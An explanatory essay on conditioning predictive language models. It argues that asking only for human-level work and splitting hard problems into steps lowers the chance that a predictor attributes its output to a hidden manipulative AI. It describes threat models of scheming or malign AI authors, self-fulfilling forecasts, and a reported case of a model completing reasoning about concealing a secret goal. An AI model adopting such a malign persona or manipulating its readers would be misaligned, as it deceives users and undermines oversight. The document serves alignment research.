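# Asking AI Predictors Only for Work a Human Could Produce, and Splitting Hard Problems to Fit That Limit

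## Why a predictor's requests might be limited to human-level work

A large language model begins as a program for predicting text. Developers give it the openings of documents, such as news articles or forum threads, and adjust it until it predicts well what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model with only this training a base model. Most people use only assistants, which developers make by training a base model further on dialogues between a user and a helpful character.

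If someone asks a base model, or predictor, for work better than any person could write, it may predict an AI author, possibly a hostile one. One proposed safeguard is to ask only for what a plausible person or group could have written (the human ceiling) and to split harder problems into steps that fit under that limit. The idea comes from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the usual example of an ambitious request is one for alignment research itself.

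### Prompts as evidence

A predictor continues text rather than following instructions, so a user gets work from it by writing the beginning of a document that makes the desired text a likely continuation. This is called conditioning. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) compare the training text to footage from a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training data. Predicting the footage well takes some model of the world, since what people write depends on what happens around them. A prompt works like a new frame of footage. The predictor shifts towards the states of the world that would most likely have produced that frame, and continues the text accordingly.

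A prompt also changes the probabilities of what came before the text, including who wrote it. Similarly, if we learn that someone will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday.

Nothing in this process selects for good work. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of asking a predictor for a great many paperclips. The predictor writes a story about someone buying them at a store, because that is how people usually get paperclips. Users who want something brilliant have the same problem. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with an essay explaining that no single solution exists. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model produced what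 at least looked like a real attempt. Users are therefore tempted to keep adding evidence to the prompt that the author is very good.

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, shows what can happen when a prompt includes more and more evidence of a researcher's ability. Jermyn's prompt introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, and opens an interview with her. The same text could describe a capable and helpful researcher, an overconfident human who happened to do well on the tests, or a machine that plays along until it can take over. Adding proofs of 132 theorems makes the overconfident human unlikely, but not the machine, which can prove theorems too. Jermyn also noted that problems people have already solved cannot show Alice to be far better than the best humans, and suggested adding solutions to open problems, confirmed by proof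 checkers and well-regarded researchers. But Jermyn pointed out that an Alice who had already taken over the world could have rigged those confirmations. Each added open problem also makes it less plausible that Alice is human.

### What very strong work implies about its author

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general point with chess. Suppose the prompt tells a predictor that a game was exceptionally strong. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that two exceptional humans had played it. In 2022, a strong enough game was almost certainly played by a computer, even if the moves were the same, because computers could by then play that well. A middling game in 2022 would still most likely have been played by people, since people play so many of them, and this is the main appeal of keeping requests modest.

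Progress in AI raises the odds that a given document was written by an AI in two ways. AI systems write a growing share of the internet, so any document is more likely to be theirs, whatever its quality. And whenever AI overtakes people at some kind of work, the best examples of that work stop looking human, as happened in chess.

Predictors do seem to draw this sort of inference about chess skill, evidently because knowing how strong a player is helps predict the next move. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained a model only to predict the next character in records of competitive games. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and did so much better than the same probe on an untrained network.

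The evidence on telling AI authors from human ones is more mixed. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single document, with no tools, and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% on who wrote the prose and 97% on who had the ideas. It did just as well on ideas when a person had put an AI's ideas into their own words. But most of these models are assistants answering a question, whereas a predictor just continues the text.

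*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined six base models using German texts. Probes separated human from AI writing well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. So at least those models contain information about whether a human or an AI wrote a text, though neither experiment measured whether this information affects how a base model continues a document.

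Hubinger and colleagues give an anecdote about continuation, in which GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article on the future of AI and signed it as the work of "an AI writer". When they put the byline at the top, the model filled in the name Sophia. Perhaps the machine-like prose had shifted its prediction of the author, or perhaps bylines at the end of an article tend to belong to machines. The model had also had some assistant-style training, which may have biased it. The anecdote is weak evidence, but the argument does not depend on it.

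The case for this limit depends on the model being a predictor, rather than an agent with its own goals that predicts well in order to get through training. The evidence so far is encouraging. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) puts the chance that pretraining alone creates a catastrophic problem at 1–5%, down from 5–10% two years earlier, because training on pure prediction has kept producing predictors through substantial scaling.

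A commenter under Jermyn's post also doubted that a language model would simulate an author, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. But the argument doesn't require detailed simulation, only that the continuation change with the likely author, and the chess model has at least the mechanisms needed for that.

### From an AI author to a hostile one

An AI author need not be hostile. The worry is that when a request goes far beyond ordinary human output, a scheming AI becomes a serious explanation for it. For example, people are very unlikely to publish a full solution to alignment one year from now by the normal route. It is also unlikely that a powerful AI with bad aims would write a fake solution to manipulate whoever might be querying a predictor. A good predictor has to compare these two probabilities, and the less likely people are to produce the requested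 work, the more likely the scheming AI becomes by comparison. This can happen even if the training data contains no such AI, as long as the predictor gives the possibility some weight.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) suggests that an AI might arrange its own world to match whatever people elsewhere are likely to ask for, either because it suspects it is inside a simulation or because it wants influence in worlds where it does not exist. This is the strangest step in the argument, and a reader who finds it far-fetched should lower their estimate of the danger.

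It is easier to show that a model can produce hostile AI characters. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a sentence in the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic assistant. The sentence was about taking care not to reveal a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AIs in stories about machine takeover. The researchers think it extremely implausible that the model's later training rewarded that goal, and more likely that the character came from the text the model first learned from.

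*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI behaviour affects how models behave, by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of it. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Neither result shows a predictor attributing excellent research to a hostile AI, but the second suggests that developers can change what share of the AIs a model predicts are hostile.

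Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a weak predictor could produce a dangerous imitation of a malign superintelligence. They compare it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, and hundreds of such people could be an existential risk, even with only human abilities. The imitator only needs to understand that such machines could exist and might try dangerous things.

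In the 2025 essay, Hubinger adds that a really weak model would be very bad at imitating such characters, and expects them to become a bigger problem as models improve. That seems right. In the 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues mostly work from the assumption that reading even one such output would be fatal, which makes sense as a worst case to plan around but much less sense as a forecast about a small model.

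All this leads them to an awkward conclusion: a predictor is safe to use in this way only if the world was going to be safe already. Suppose a user asks for the alignment research of ten years from now. If hostile AIs are unlikely to exist by then, a good predictor will mostly predict human researchers, and the user gets honest work. If hostile AIs are likely, a good predictor will include them in its forecast, and the user ends up reading what they wrote. The tool works where things were going well anyway and fails where someone needed it. Asking about the present instead of the future is no escape, since a full solution that appears today is so improbable that an AI already hidden in the world may explain it best. (Strictly, what counts is how likely the predictor rates such AIs, which may differ from how likely they are.)

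The conclusion applies most strongly to requests for documents whose existence would need an unusual explanation, such as a hidden superintelligence having written them. The argument for limiting requests to human-level work is that when plenty of living people could have written a document, there is very little reason to suppose that a superintelligence did.

### Where the two halves came from

The first version of the idea did not limit requests to human-level work. Besides the interview with Alice, Jermyn proposed describing a world so cautious that its people solve alignment without AI. They ban research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, spend 2% of the world's income on alignment for two thousand years and publish a textbook in the year 4000.

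A commenter replied that the most likely history behind such an odd world might be that an AI took over and is now staging it so that the AI will be copied into our world. The commenter preferred to ask only for worlds that are reasonably likely given the present, and to get the extra thinking from HCH, an idealised scheme in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the same arrangement. This proposal already contains both parts of the safeguard, which are keeping each request plausible and dividing the work to solve harder problems. The next person to reply asked why a staged world should be more likely than one where people just happened to do something weird, and that is still a good question to ask about any particular request.

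In September 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger named this danger "simulation risk". They reasoned that the risk was near zero because nobody was running simulations of this kind, so a user could accept a small increase in it to reduce other risks, such as running out of time before powerful AI arrives. For example, a user could run several simulations on different sub-problems and have people combine the results, though this helps only with the parts of a problem that can be solved separately. They left open how to run simulations in sequence, with each building on the last. They thought that simply inserting the earlier results would probably fail, because the starting point becomes less believable each time.

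Hubinger and colleagues carried both ideas into the 2023 paper, as separate entries in a list of eight possible answers to the problem of AI authors. Under "Factor the problem and run parallel conditionals", they propose many parallel runs, each covering a period too short for a deceptive AI to be likely. Under "Ask for less", they accept that it is unsafe to ask a pretrained model for anything better than a human would likely produce, so they keep requests within that limit and expect other techniques to take over as models improve.

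They doubted most ways of combining predictors with problem splitting. Feeding one run's output into the next makes the result less and less plausible, since a year of research that appears overnight is harder to believe than the same research after a year. In their view, this rules out most of factored cognition, the research programme that asks whether hard thinking can be split into many small tasks. Training the model on the combined answers would be worse, because the model would learn from AI-written text and have more reason to predict an AI author. They thought some schemes of this type might avoid the problem, but were pessimistic overall.

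Someone who wants to combine the two proposals all the same has six jobs to do, in this order:

1. Set the ceiling, which means deciding how good a piece of work to ask for.
2. Price the request, by estimating how likely such a text would be to appear with no manipulative AI behind it.
3. Split the problem into steps that a person could do.
4. Pass results from one step to the next without making the next prompt unbelievable, or arrange the work so that no step needs another's output.
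5. Control errors, since a single bad step can spoil whatever other steps build on it.
6. Judge the whole, because answers that a person could have written one at a time may add up to something that no person could have.

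## Choosing how much to ask for

The proposal to "ask for less" involves two limits that are easy to confuse. The human ceiling is the best work that people could plausibly have written. If a text is beyond it, the predictor will assign more probability to some other author. The capability elicitation frontier is the best work the model can produce, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking for anything better adds risk and gains nothing. A user has to stay within both limits, so they should ask for no more than the lower one allows.

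### Median human and max human

Hubinger and colleagues set the strict limit at what the median human would write, and expect careless prompting to become unsafe above that level. Taken literally, this limit rules out nearly all research, because the median human doesn't do research.

The looser ceiling, "max human", covers anything some conceivable group of people could do without AI. The paper's example is what highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. In the paper's view, a user can't simply ask for work at this level. The hope is that other techniques, such as describing a world where AI progress has stalled, will raise the safe limit towards it. Above max human these techniques stop helping, because asking for something no human society could do almost guarantees that the model will predict an AI author.

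A request that stays under max human isn't necessarily safe. Max human is the limit of what people could write, while the strict ceiling depends on what they would probably write. Perhaps a hundred of the world's best researchers could spend five years on one problem with unlimited money. But such projects are very rare, so a document that claims to come from one still needs explaining, and one possible explanation is that a hidden AI wrote it. Staying under max human only means that an AI author isn't practically certain. How likely an AI author is depends on the particular request, so the next step is to estimate that probability.

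Both ceilings apply to one task at a time, which leaves room to split a large problem into modest tasks. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a predictor that simulates many slightly superhuman researchers for a very long time still counts as only slightly superhuman.

### Finding the frontier

A model asked for more than it can do will often still produce its best work, but the user takes on extra risk without getting anything better. So "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad title to put in a prompt until the model can write one.

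They suggest a simple way to find the right level:

1. List several requests for the same job, from a document that is likely to exist down to one that is very unlikely.
2. Start with the likeliest, take samples from the model and measure their quality.
3. Move down the list, and stop once quality stops improving.

They leave the details to the user. Suppose someone wants a plan for an experiment that checks whether a model hides its abilities during safety tests. The table gives a possible list, with invented average marks out of 100 for two predictors.

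| Document that the prompt describes | Weaker predictor (invented) | Stronger predictor (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A student's forum post | 38 | 45 |
| A working researcher's blog post | 52 | 61 |
| A paper accepted at a good conference | 60 | 74 |
| The paper that won the conference's main prize | 61 | 83 |
| The final report of 100 leading researchers after five years | 60 | 91 |
| A test that no possible model could ever fool | 61 | 96 |

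With the weaker predictor, the user should ask for the accepted paper. The marks below that row differ by only a point or so, which is probably noise, and the stranger documents would only add risk. With the stronger predictor, quality keeps rising through the last row, so the procedure never gives a reason to stop. The user has to rely on the human ceiling instead. It excludes the last row, which is probably beyond any group of people, and makes the five-year report doubtful. A cautious user would stay with the accepted paper, since people write thousands of those.

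Small samples give noisier scores than a user might expect. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) measured the Elo rating of a chess model that takes written instructions about playing style. Beginners are rated around 500 on this scale and top professionals around 3000. The margin of error was about 70 points either way after 100 games and 21 after 2,000. One version of the model seemed to lose 66 points when told to attack at all costs, but it lost 165 in a longer test of 1,000 games. Research plans are harder to score than chess games, so if a user grades only three samples per row, the scores will mostly reflect noise.

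The procedure also can't detect a change of author, because it measures only quality. If the predicted author changes from a person to a capable machine partway down the list of requests, the marks may well go up. A sudden jump in marks between two neighbouring requests is therefore a reason to stop and investigate, even though the rule as written is to continue. Small steps are safer than large ones because the user can only find the frontier by going slightly past it.

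### Models that are told how good to be

The procedure assumes that a model's work improves as the requested quality rises, up to a point, and then levels off. Chess is a good test of this because ratings measure both the quality requested and the quality produced. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million online games, each beginning with the two players' ratings, and then let versions of it play people online.

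When Allie took its opponent's rating as its target and chose moves without looking ahead, it performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. Another version, which always aimed for 2500 and always played its top choice, reached 2260 against those same strong players. Allie could therefore play weakly on request, but not as strongly as asked. More computation helped where asking for a higher rating no longer did. The researchers closed the gap by letting the model search through possible continuations, for longer in positions where a person would stop to think, and this version performed at 2528.

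A label works only if the training data connected it with quality. Telling Badanin's model to "play like an 800 rated player" or "play badly on purpose" did not change its strength beyond the margin of error. Badanin's explanation is that no description in the training data accompanied weak play. Instructions that named specific bad habits did weaken the model, and its rating dropped from 1794 to 1605 when it was told to move instantly and ignore every threat. Someone who wants modest work from a text predictor should probably describe the modest document, including where it appeared and what it contains, rather than rely on a phrase like "of average quality".

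Prompts can also set the level by accident. The chess model in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* played worse on boards that began with 20 random moves, possibly because those moves looked like weak play and the model predicted more of it. Adding a pattern associated with high skill to the model's internal activity raised its win rate on those boards by up to 2.6 times. A carelessly written prompt may lower the quality of an answer in the same way, leading the user to place the frontier too low.

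### Targets beyond the training data

Other experiments use rewards instead of ratings. Researchers train a model on recordings of a video game or a simulated robot, and label each moment with the total reward that followed. The user sets a target reward, and the model chooses actions that fit it. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), the reward the model achieved closely followed the target on every task. On the game Seaquest, setting a target above the best recorded result was sometimes useful.

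That is the exception. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested targets above the recorded maximum on a simulated walking task. When trained on recordings of mostly poor walking, a simpler kind of model improved as the target rose towards the best recorded result, then rapidly got worse. The decision transformer's performance held steady. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring targets absent from its training data, which it could do because its design keeps the target separate from the rest of the input. When they merged the two so that the model could no longer ignore the target, its performance collapsed as well.

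*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) similarly found that higher targets generally help within a reasonable range, but extreme ones can hurt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains why the results vary so much. A target far above the data is "an extrapolation request", and training does not constrain how the model responds to it.

In games that involve chance, asking a model for a top score may also lead it to copy reckless bets, because some of the best recorded scores come from reckless bets that happened to win. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the method, which arises when the measure of success differs from what the user wants. Similarly, asking for an astonishing research breakthrough could make the predictor favour authors who guessed wildly or were overconfident.

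These results support the advice to stop when quality levels off, because asking for more may make a model ignore the request, perform worse or gamble. They are not evidence about hostile authors, because the walking recordings contained nobody with a reason to deceive, so a bad target there produced only bad walking.

Asking for work at a modest level also doesn't guarantee that the output stays at that level. *Transcendence* (2024) trained chess models only on games by players below a certain rating, without showing the models the ratings. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, such a model can play better than the players it learned from if it sticks closely to its most likely moves. This is plausibly because players make different mistakes, so the most likely move avoids many of them. A model can therefore produce work somewhat better than human work by predicting humans, without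 predicting an AI author.

### Human-level work that no human wrote

The ceiling excludes AI authors only while people write most of the work at that level. By late 2026, AI systems write a great deal of text that a competent person could have written. A decent article on a common subject is well under the ceiling, but the predictor still can't determine whether a person wrote it. Asking for even less may not help, because people now get bland, competent, general articles from AI assistants. A quirky and brilliant essay might be more likely to have a human author.

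If the user wants a human author, the prompt therefore has to supply other evidence of one, such as a date, a byline or a place of publication. Developers could also filter the training data. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text, hoping the model will learn that none of the text it predicts comes from an AI. They see three difficulties. If any AI text remains, that lesson no longer fits the data. Nobody knows how to control what the model learns from the filtering. And a malign superintelligence could get people to write what it wanted, so even purely human text could reflect its influence.

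But an AI author may not matter much if it is an ordinary assistant. Hubinger and colleagues accept that it would be enough to exclude malign AIs, because a text by a well-behaved AI is fine to read. An assistant asked for an article usually just writes it, so a predictor that imitates the result gives its user roughly what millions of people already get from assistants directly, including the usual errors and flattery. Imitating an AI that wrote a document to manipulate whoever requested it would be very different.

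The predictor may not be able to tell whether the AI it is predicting is helpful or hostile. A hostile AI that is biding its time would write the same recipe as a helpful one, so the uncertainty is harmless in that case. The texts might differ where a hostile author has something to gain, for example in security software or in advice on how to supervise AI systems. Alignment research is clearly such a case. Hubinger and colleagues regard text by humans, even unusual humans, as fairly safe, but refuse to extend this judgment to text by AIs.

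They have another worry that applies even to well-behaved AIs. If the predicted world contains other predictors, a model may start to account for how predictions affect events, and choose a forecast that makes itself come true. To avoid this, they would prefer a predicted world with no powerful AI in it. The risk seems remote for someone who wants a single article, but it is more serious for forecasts of prices or elections, which people act on.

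So an ordinary assistant is not dangerous in the same way, and on most subjects a user can treat it like a human author of unknown reliability. The ceiling could rise as assistants improve, because superhuman work would then have a harmless explanation too, but only if the assistants are trustworthy at that level. Hubinger and colleagues ask why people who knew how to build an AI that deserves this trust wouldn't use it directly. Their partial answer is that a prompt can describe more careful testing and better coordination between developers than the real world has. They would use such descriptions as a backstop, but don't want to depend on them.

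### The reasoning behind human-level text

Asking only for text a human could write also doesn't determine how much ability goes into producing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting human text can take far more intelligence than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but to predict it, the model has to recover the primes from the product, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, a person may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps.

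Yudkowsky points out that a model learns to predict which errors a person will make, and that this requires more understanding than making them. An actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce all their blunders on stage is not as blunder-prone as they are. This bears most directly on the ceiling, because text at the level of a median human may likewise come from a system that knows much better.

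In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found something like this in Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of players at a given rating. They collected over a million positions in which the model blundered when set to a low rating and played the best move when set to a high one. Then they trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in the model's internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating, so the model still represented threats when it was predicting the moves of a beginner who would miss them.

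The researchers next retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of that gain came from training on the right answers for positions of this type, and the layer retrained for one concept did much worse on others. Still, the internal activity must already have contained the information needed for strong play. Maia-2 is a small specialist model, and nobody has shown that when a text predictor is asked for a mediocre essay, its internal activity likewise contains the information needed for a better one.

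Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that predictors may think in very unhuman ways and will exceed humans in the limit. But he asked whether, before that limit, a model thinks cleverly in order to predict what a person would write, or gets its cleverness from predicting the person's reasoning steps. He suggested having a model predict how a news story turns out, both directly and by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the outcome. If the second method predicts better, the model gets some of its ability from the human reasoning it copies. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, and thought AI would transform the world well before models reached the limit Yudkowsky described.

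The ceiling gives more protection if a predictor mostly copies human steps, because keeping its text at human level then also keeps much of its thinking at that level, where the user can read it. If the predictor does most of the work before writing the first word, the ceiling limits only the text. Others in the same discussion doubted that we can infer much about what a model learns from the difficulty of its training task. People want to predict lottery numbers, for example, but the difficulty of doing so is no evidence of how clever they are.

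### Whether imitation is safe anyway

Hidden ability is dangerous only if something uses it for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not wipe out humanity. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, which training strongly discourages.

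Most of the opposing arguments Cohen and Hutter consider involve one part of the system taking over the rest. For instance, a good predictor has to decide what to think about, so it may contain a part that plans how to make predictions accurate. Hubinger and colleagues also expect any competent predictor to plan its own use of computation. This part could decide that it would predict better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest picture of its situation includes only the computation, and it has no reason to think about controlling anything outside.

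Another worry is that part of the model could have its own goal, imitate people faithfully during training, and wait for a chance to act. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would do almost nothing in training except approve the output of the component that does the imitating, so training would tend to replace it or put it to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post, is similarly optimistic about imitation but concedes that getting a model to generalise as a faithful simulation is really hard.

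Cohen and Hutter also discuss a scenario from Gwern Branwen that is close to the danger the ceiling is meant to prevent. In it, an imitator comes to treat its own recent text as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story. They think this would happen only if someone deliberately started such a story. Even then, the story would not contain a working plan for taking over the world, because the imitated author is a human who doesn't know how to do that.

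Cohen and Hutter assume that a good learner stays with the true and simple explanation of its data, which is that people wrote it. But Hubinger and colleagues expect a strange enough prompt to move the predictor to an explanation it has never seen an example of. Cohen and Hutter could be right about ordinary prompts, and Hubinger and colleagues about very strange ones.

The case for imitation also has practical limits. It applies to systems trained on human behaviour, but the web text of late 2026 includes a lot of writing by AIs. One can also object that no human has ever had the chance to take total control, so nobody knows what a faithful imitation would do with it, though human-level text is unlikely to provide that chance. And an agent built from a safe predictor is not necessarily safe. Developers often train assistants with rewards while penalising them for straying too far from the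 original predictor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard.

### Different ceilings for different fields and dates

The ceiling depends on who could have written a text, so it differs between fields. In chess, the strongest games now suggest a computer, so the safe level is some way below the human maximum. In a field where AI systems still do poorly, even the best human work would suggest a human author, and the user could ask for it with less worry. The user has to judge how much of the work at a given level comes from people, and do so separately for each kind of document, since an essay and the proof it discusses may need different ceilings.

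The date of the text matters as much. A technical survey dated 2015 almost certainly had human authors, while the same survey dated late 2026 might not. If the date is far in the future, a later AI could have written the text, and if it is very near, people would have too little time to produce a large result.

Hubinger and colleagues' five-year example shows how hard it is to choose a date. Suppose a user in late 2026 wants a report on five years of work by a large team. If the prompt dates the report 2031, the predictor has to allow for five more years of AI progress. If the prompt dates it 2026, the team must have worked unnoticed since 2021, which is odd for leading researchers. An earlier date rules out most AI authors, but then the team can't know about anything discovered since.

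Earlier dates create another problem if the model's training data runs up to the present, because the data is then evidence that no such report appeared in, say, 2018. The model might respond to the prompt as if the past had been different, which is what the user wants, but it might also treat the document as fiction or the record as tampered with. Hubinger and colleagues would avoid this by training a model only on older data and asking about the period between the end of that data and the present, though the model would then lack everything it could have learned from newer text.

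With an ordinary model, the user can at least make the date and the contents agree. In a prompt for a 2018 paper, the user should mention only methods and results that existed in 2018, and ask for no more progress than researchers could have made then. One reference to a later system would show that the date is false, and the date was the main evidence that a human wrote the paper.

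## Estimating the risk of a request, and when splitting lowers it

A user can estimate how likely the predictor is to attribute the result of a request to a manipulative AI. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger base this estimate on two numbers. The first, n, is the probability the predictor assigns, before reading the prompt, to a world with no manipulative AI at work. The second, x, is the natural probability of the request, meaning the chance that such a world would produce the document the prompt describes.

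Suppose n is 0.99 and x is 0.01, and picture a million possible worlds. In 990,000 of them there is no manipulative AI, and the document appears in 1% of those, or 9,900. The other 10,000 worlds contain a manipulative AI, which always produces the document. The prompt rules out every world without the document. That leaves 19,900 worlds, and only about half of them are natural. In general:

chance of a natural output = nx / (nx + 1 − n)

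So a request multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/x. Those odds barely change if the request is for something common, but become roughly even if it is for something about as unlikely as a manipulative AI.

### What the formula assumes

Some of the assumptions are favourable. The predictor is extremely capable and aims only to predict the current text well. The user's own world contains no manipulative AI, since the user would be in trouble anyway if it did. Other assumptions are close to the worst case. The manipulative AI foresees any request and, with probability near 1, arranges its world to match it, and anyone who reads its output loses at once.

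The formula also assumes that if such an AI exists, it wrote the output. This is much too pessimistic for ordinary documents. A forum post about tomatoes has a natural probability of nearly 1, so with n at 0.99 the formula gives a 1% risk. But even in a world with a hidden AI, people would write almost all posts about tomatoes. If the AI wrote one in a thousand of them, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000. The formula suits strange requests better, because the AI's interference could be the main reason such a document exists.

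A longer predicted period lowers n because a manipulative AI has more time to appear. Lucassen and Hubinger think ten years of research might be fine but a thousand would be dangerous, even if nothing else about the request is odd.

On the other hand, x only has to cover writing the text. The user only wants to copy the paper, so a predicted world can supply a good plan for solving a problem even if the plan could never get the political support it would need in reality. But a policy victory or a researcher's unwritten skill in the predicted world doesn't help the user, who can't copy it.

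### When a request is not worth making

Lucassen and Hubinger argue that a user should never request anything whose natural probability, x, is below the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. With n at 0.99, the odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 99. If another approach has an even chance of success, the floor for x is about 0.01. If the other approach has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, the floor rises to about 0.04. At the floor, the request is as likely to give a natural output as the alternative is to work, so the user gains nothing by making it. They add that a user would need extraordinary confidence in their forecasts to go near the floor.

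They are willing to accept a lot of risk because their alternative is so bad. In their toy example, solving alignment takes 35 years on average and powerful AI arrives after 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two are independent, alignment is solved in time only about 8% of the time. Requests that saved ten years would raise that to 50%, so by this reasoning they would be worth making at a risk of up to about 84%. Someone who could write the document themselves a month later should accept far less risk.

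### Asking for less detail

Adam Jermyn, replying under the post, objected to the assumption that the AI meets any condition with probability near 1. If the AI has to guess what the user will ask for, and guesses right with probability p, the request multiplies the odds that the output comes from an AI by p/x instead of 1/x. The user could make a right guess less likely by writing ten requests that would each do the job and choosing one at random. The AI would then guess right at most one time in ten. With n at 0.99 and x at 0.01, this would raise the chance of a natural output from about 50% to 91%.

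Lucassen replied that the user gets the same benefit without randomising. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive helpful events, each with a natural probability of 1/8. If they weren't mutually exclusive, the AI could arrange all four at once and wouldn't need to guess. If the user picks one at random, there is a 1/4 chance that the AI has prepared it, so the odds of the AI double. But the user could instead ask for a world in which any one of the four happens. This has a natural probability of 1/2, so asking for it also doubles the odds.

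Jermyn concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that achieves the goal. For example, a user who needs a sound experimental design should not also specify that it won a prize, that a particular laboratory funded it and that three famous researchers praised it. Lucassen agreed, though he wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomising altogether. Specific stories don't belong in the prompt, but they are still useful for estimating x, because it is easier to judge whether something could happen after imagining how.

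This seems to conflict with the advice to include a date or byline, but those details can still be worth including. An early date raises n. A byline helps against ordinary AI-written text, which rarely carries a real researcher's name, but against an AI that can fake anything, it only makes the request less likely.

### Ten steps, together or separately

Suppose a problem splits into ten independent steps, and no step needs another's output (feeding results forward changes the natural probability of later requests). The user can ask for the whole solution in one document, which has a natural probability of x^10, or make ten separate requests, each with a natural probability of x. With n at 0.99, the results are as follows.

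| Natural probability of each step | Whole solution requested at once: chance it is natural | Ten separate requests: chance all are natural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Splitting a problem lowers the risk a lot when the steps are hard and raises it slightly when they are easy. The improbabilities of the steps multiply in a single request for everything, which makes a manipulated world more likely. Ten separate requests keep each improbability modest, but each one adds another chance of a manipulated world. Even if every step were certain to exist naturally, all ten answers would be natural only about 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a single request.

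When the risks are small, the risk of asking for everything at once is about (1 − n) divided by x to the power of the number of steps. The risk of asking separately is about (1 − n)/x, multiplied by the number of steps. Setting the two equal gives the natural probability at which splitting stops helping:

- 0.5 for two steps
- 0.77 for ten steps
- 0.95 for a hundred steps

The n is the hardest number to estimate, but it cancels out, so a user can decide whether to split by judging only how likely the steps are. The size of the risk still depends heavily on n. If the predictor assigned manipulative AIs a probability of one in a million, ten separate requests at 0.1 each would all be natural with probability 0.9999, but the single request would still be natural with probability only 0.0001.

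In the last row of the table, splitting raises the risk even though people could easily write each step. But ten such steps make a whole that isn't very unlikely either, so the user could ask for it directly and stay under the human ceiling. With a hundred steps at 0.9 each, splitting lowers the risk, because the single request is natural with probability 0.003 and the separate requests are all natural with probability 0.33. The formula also overstates the risk of ordinary documents, so it probably exaggerates the risk that splitting adds when the steps are easy.

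Whether the steps are independent matters more. If the same excellent team would do either all ten steps or none of them, and such a team exists with probability 0.1, then the whole solution is as likely as any single step. A single request for the whole solution would be natural 91% of the time, while ten separate requests would all be natural only 38% of the time. So splitting lowers the risk when the difficulty comes from needing many unrelated unlikely events, but not when one unlikely fact, such as an unusually good team, would explain all the results.

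### A two-step plan, and doing part of it yourself

Lucassen and Hubinger work through a plan with an easy step that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a hard one that succeeds with probability 0.1. The user can also carry out either step in reality. For three values of n, their formulas give these chances of overall success.

| Approach | n = 0.5 | n = 0.9 | n = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request both steps together | 0.083 | 0.45 | 0.899 |
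| Request each step separately | 0.043 | 0.42 | 0.898 |
| Do the easy step, request the hard one | 0.082 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Request the easy step, do the hard one | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| Do both steps | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Requesting both steps together always beats the two mixed approaches. If the user does the easy step in reality, it fails 10% of the time. If the user includes it in the request, the predictor leaves out the worlds where it fails, and the only downside is a slightly higher chance that the predicted work comes from an AI.

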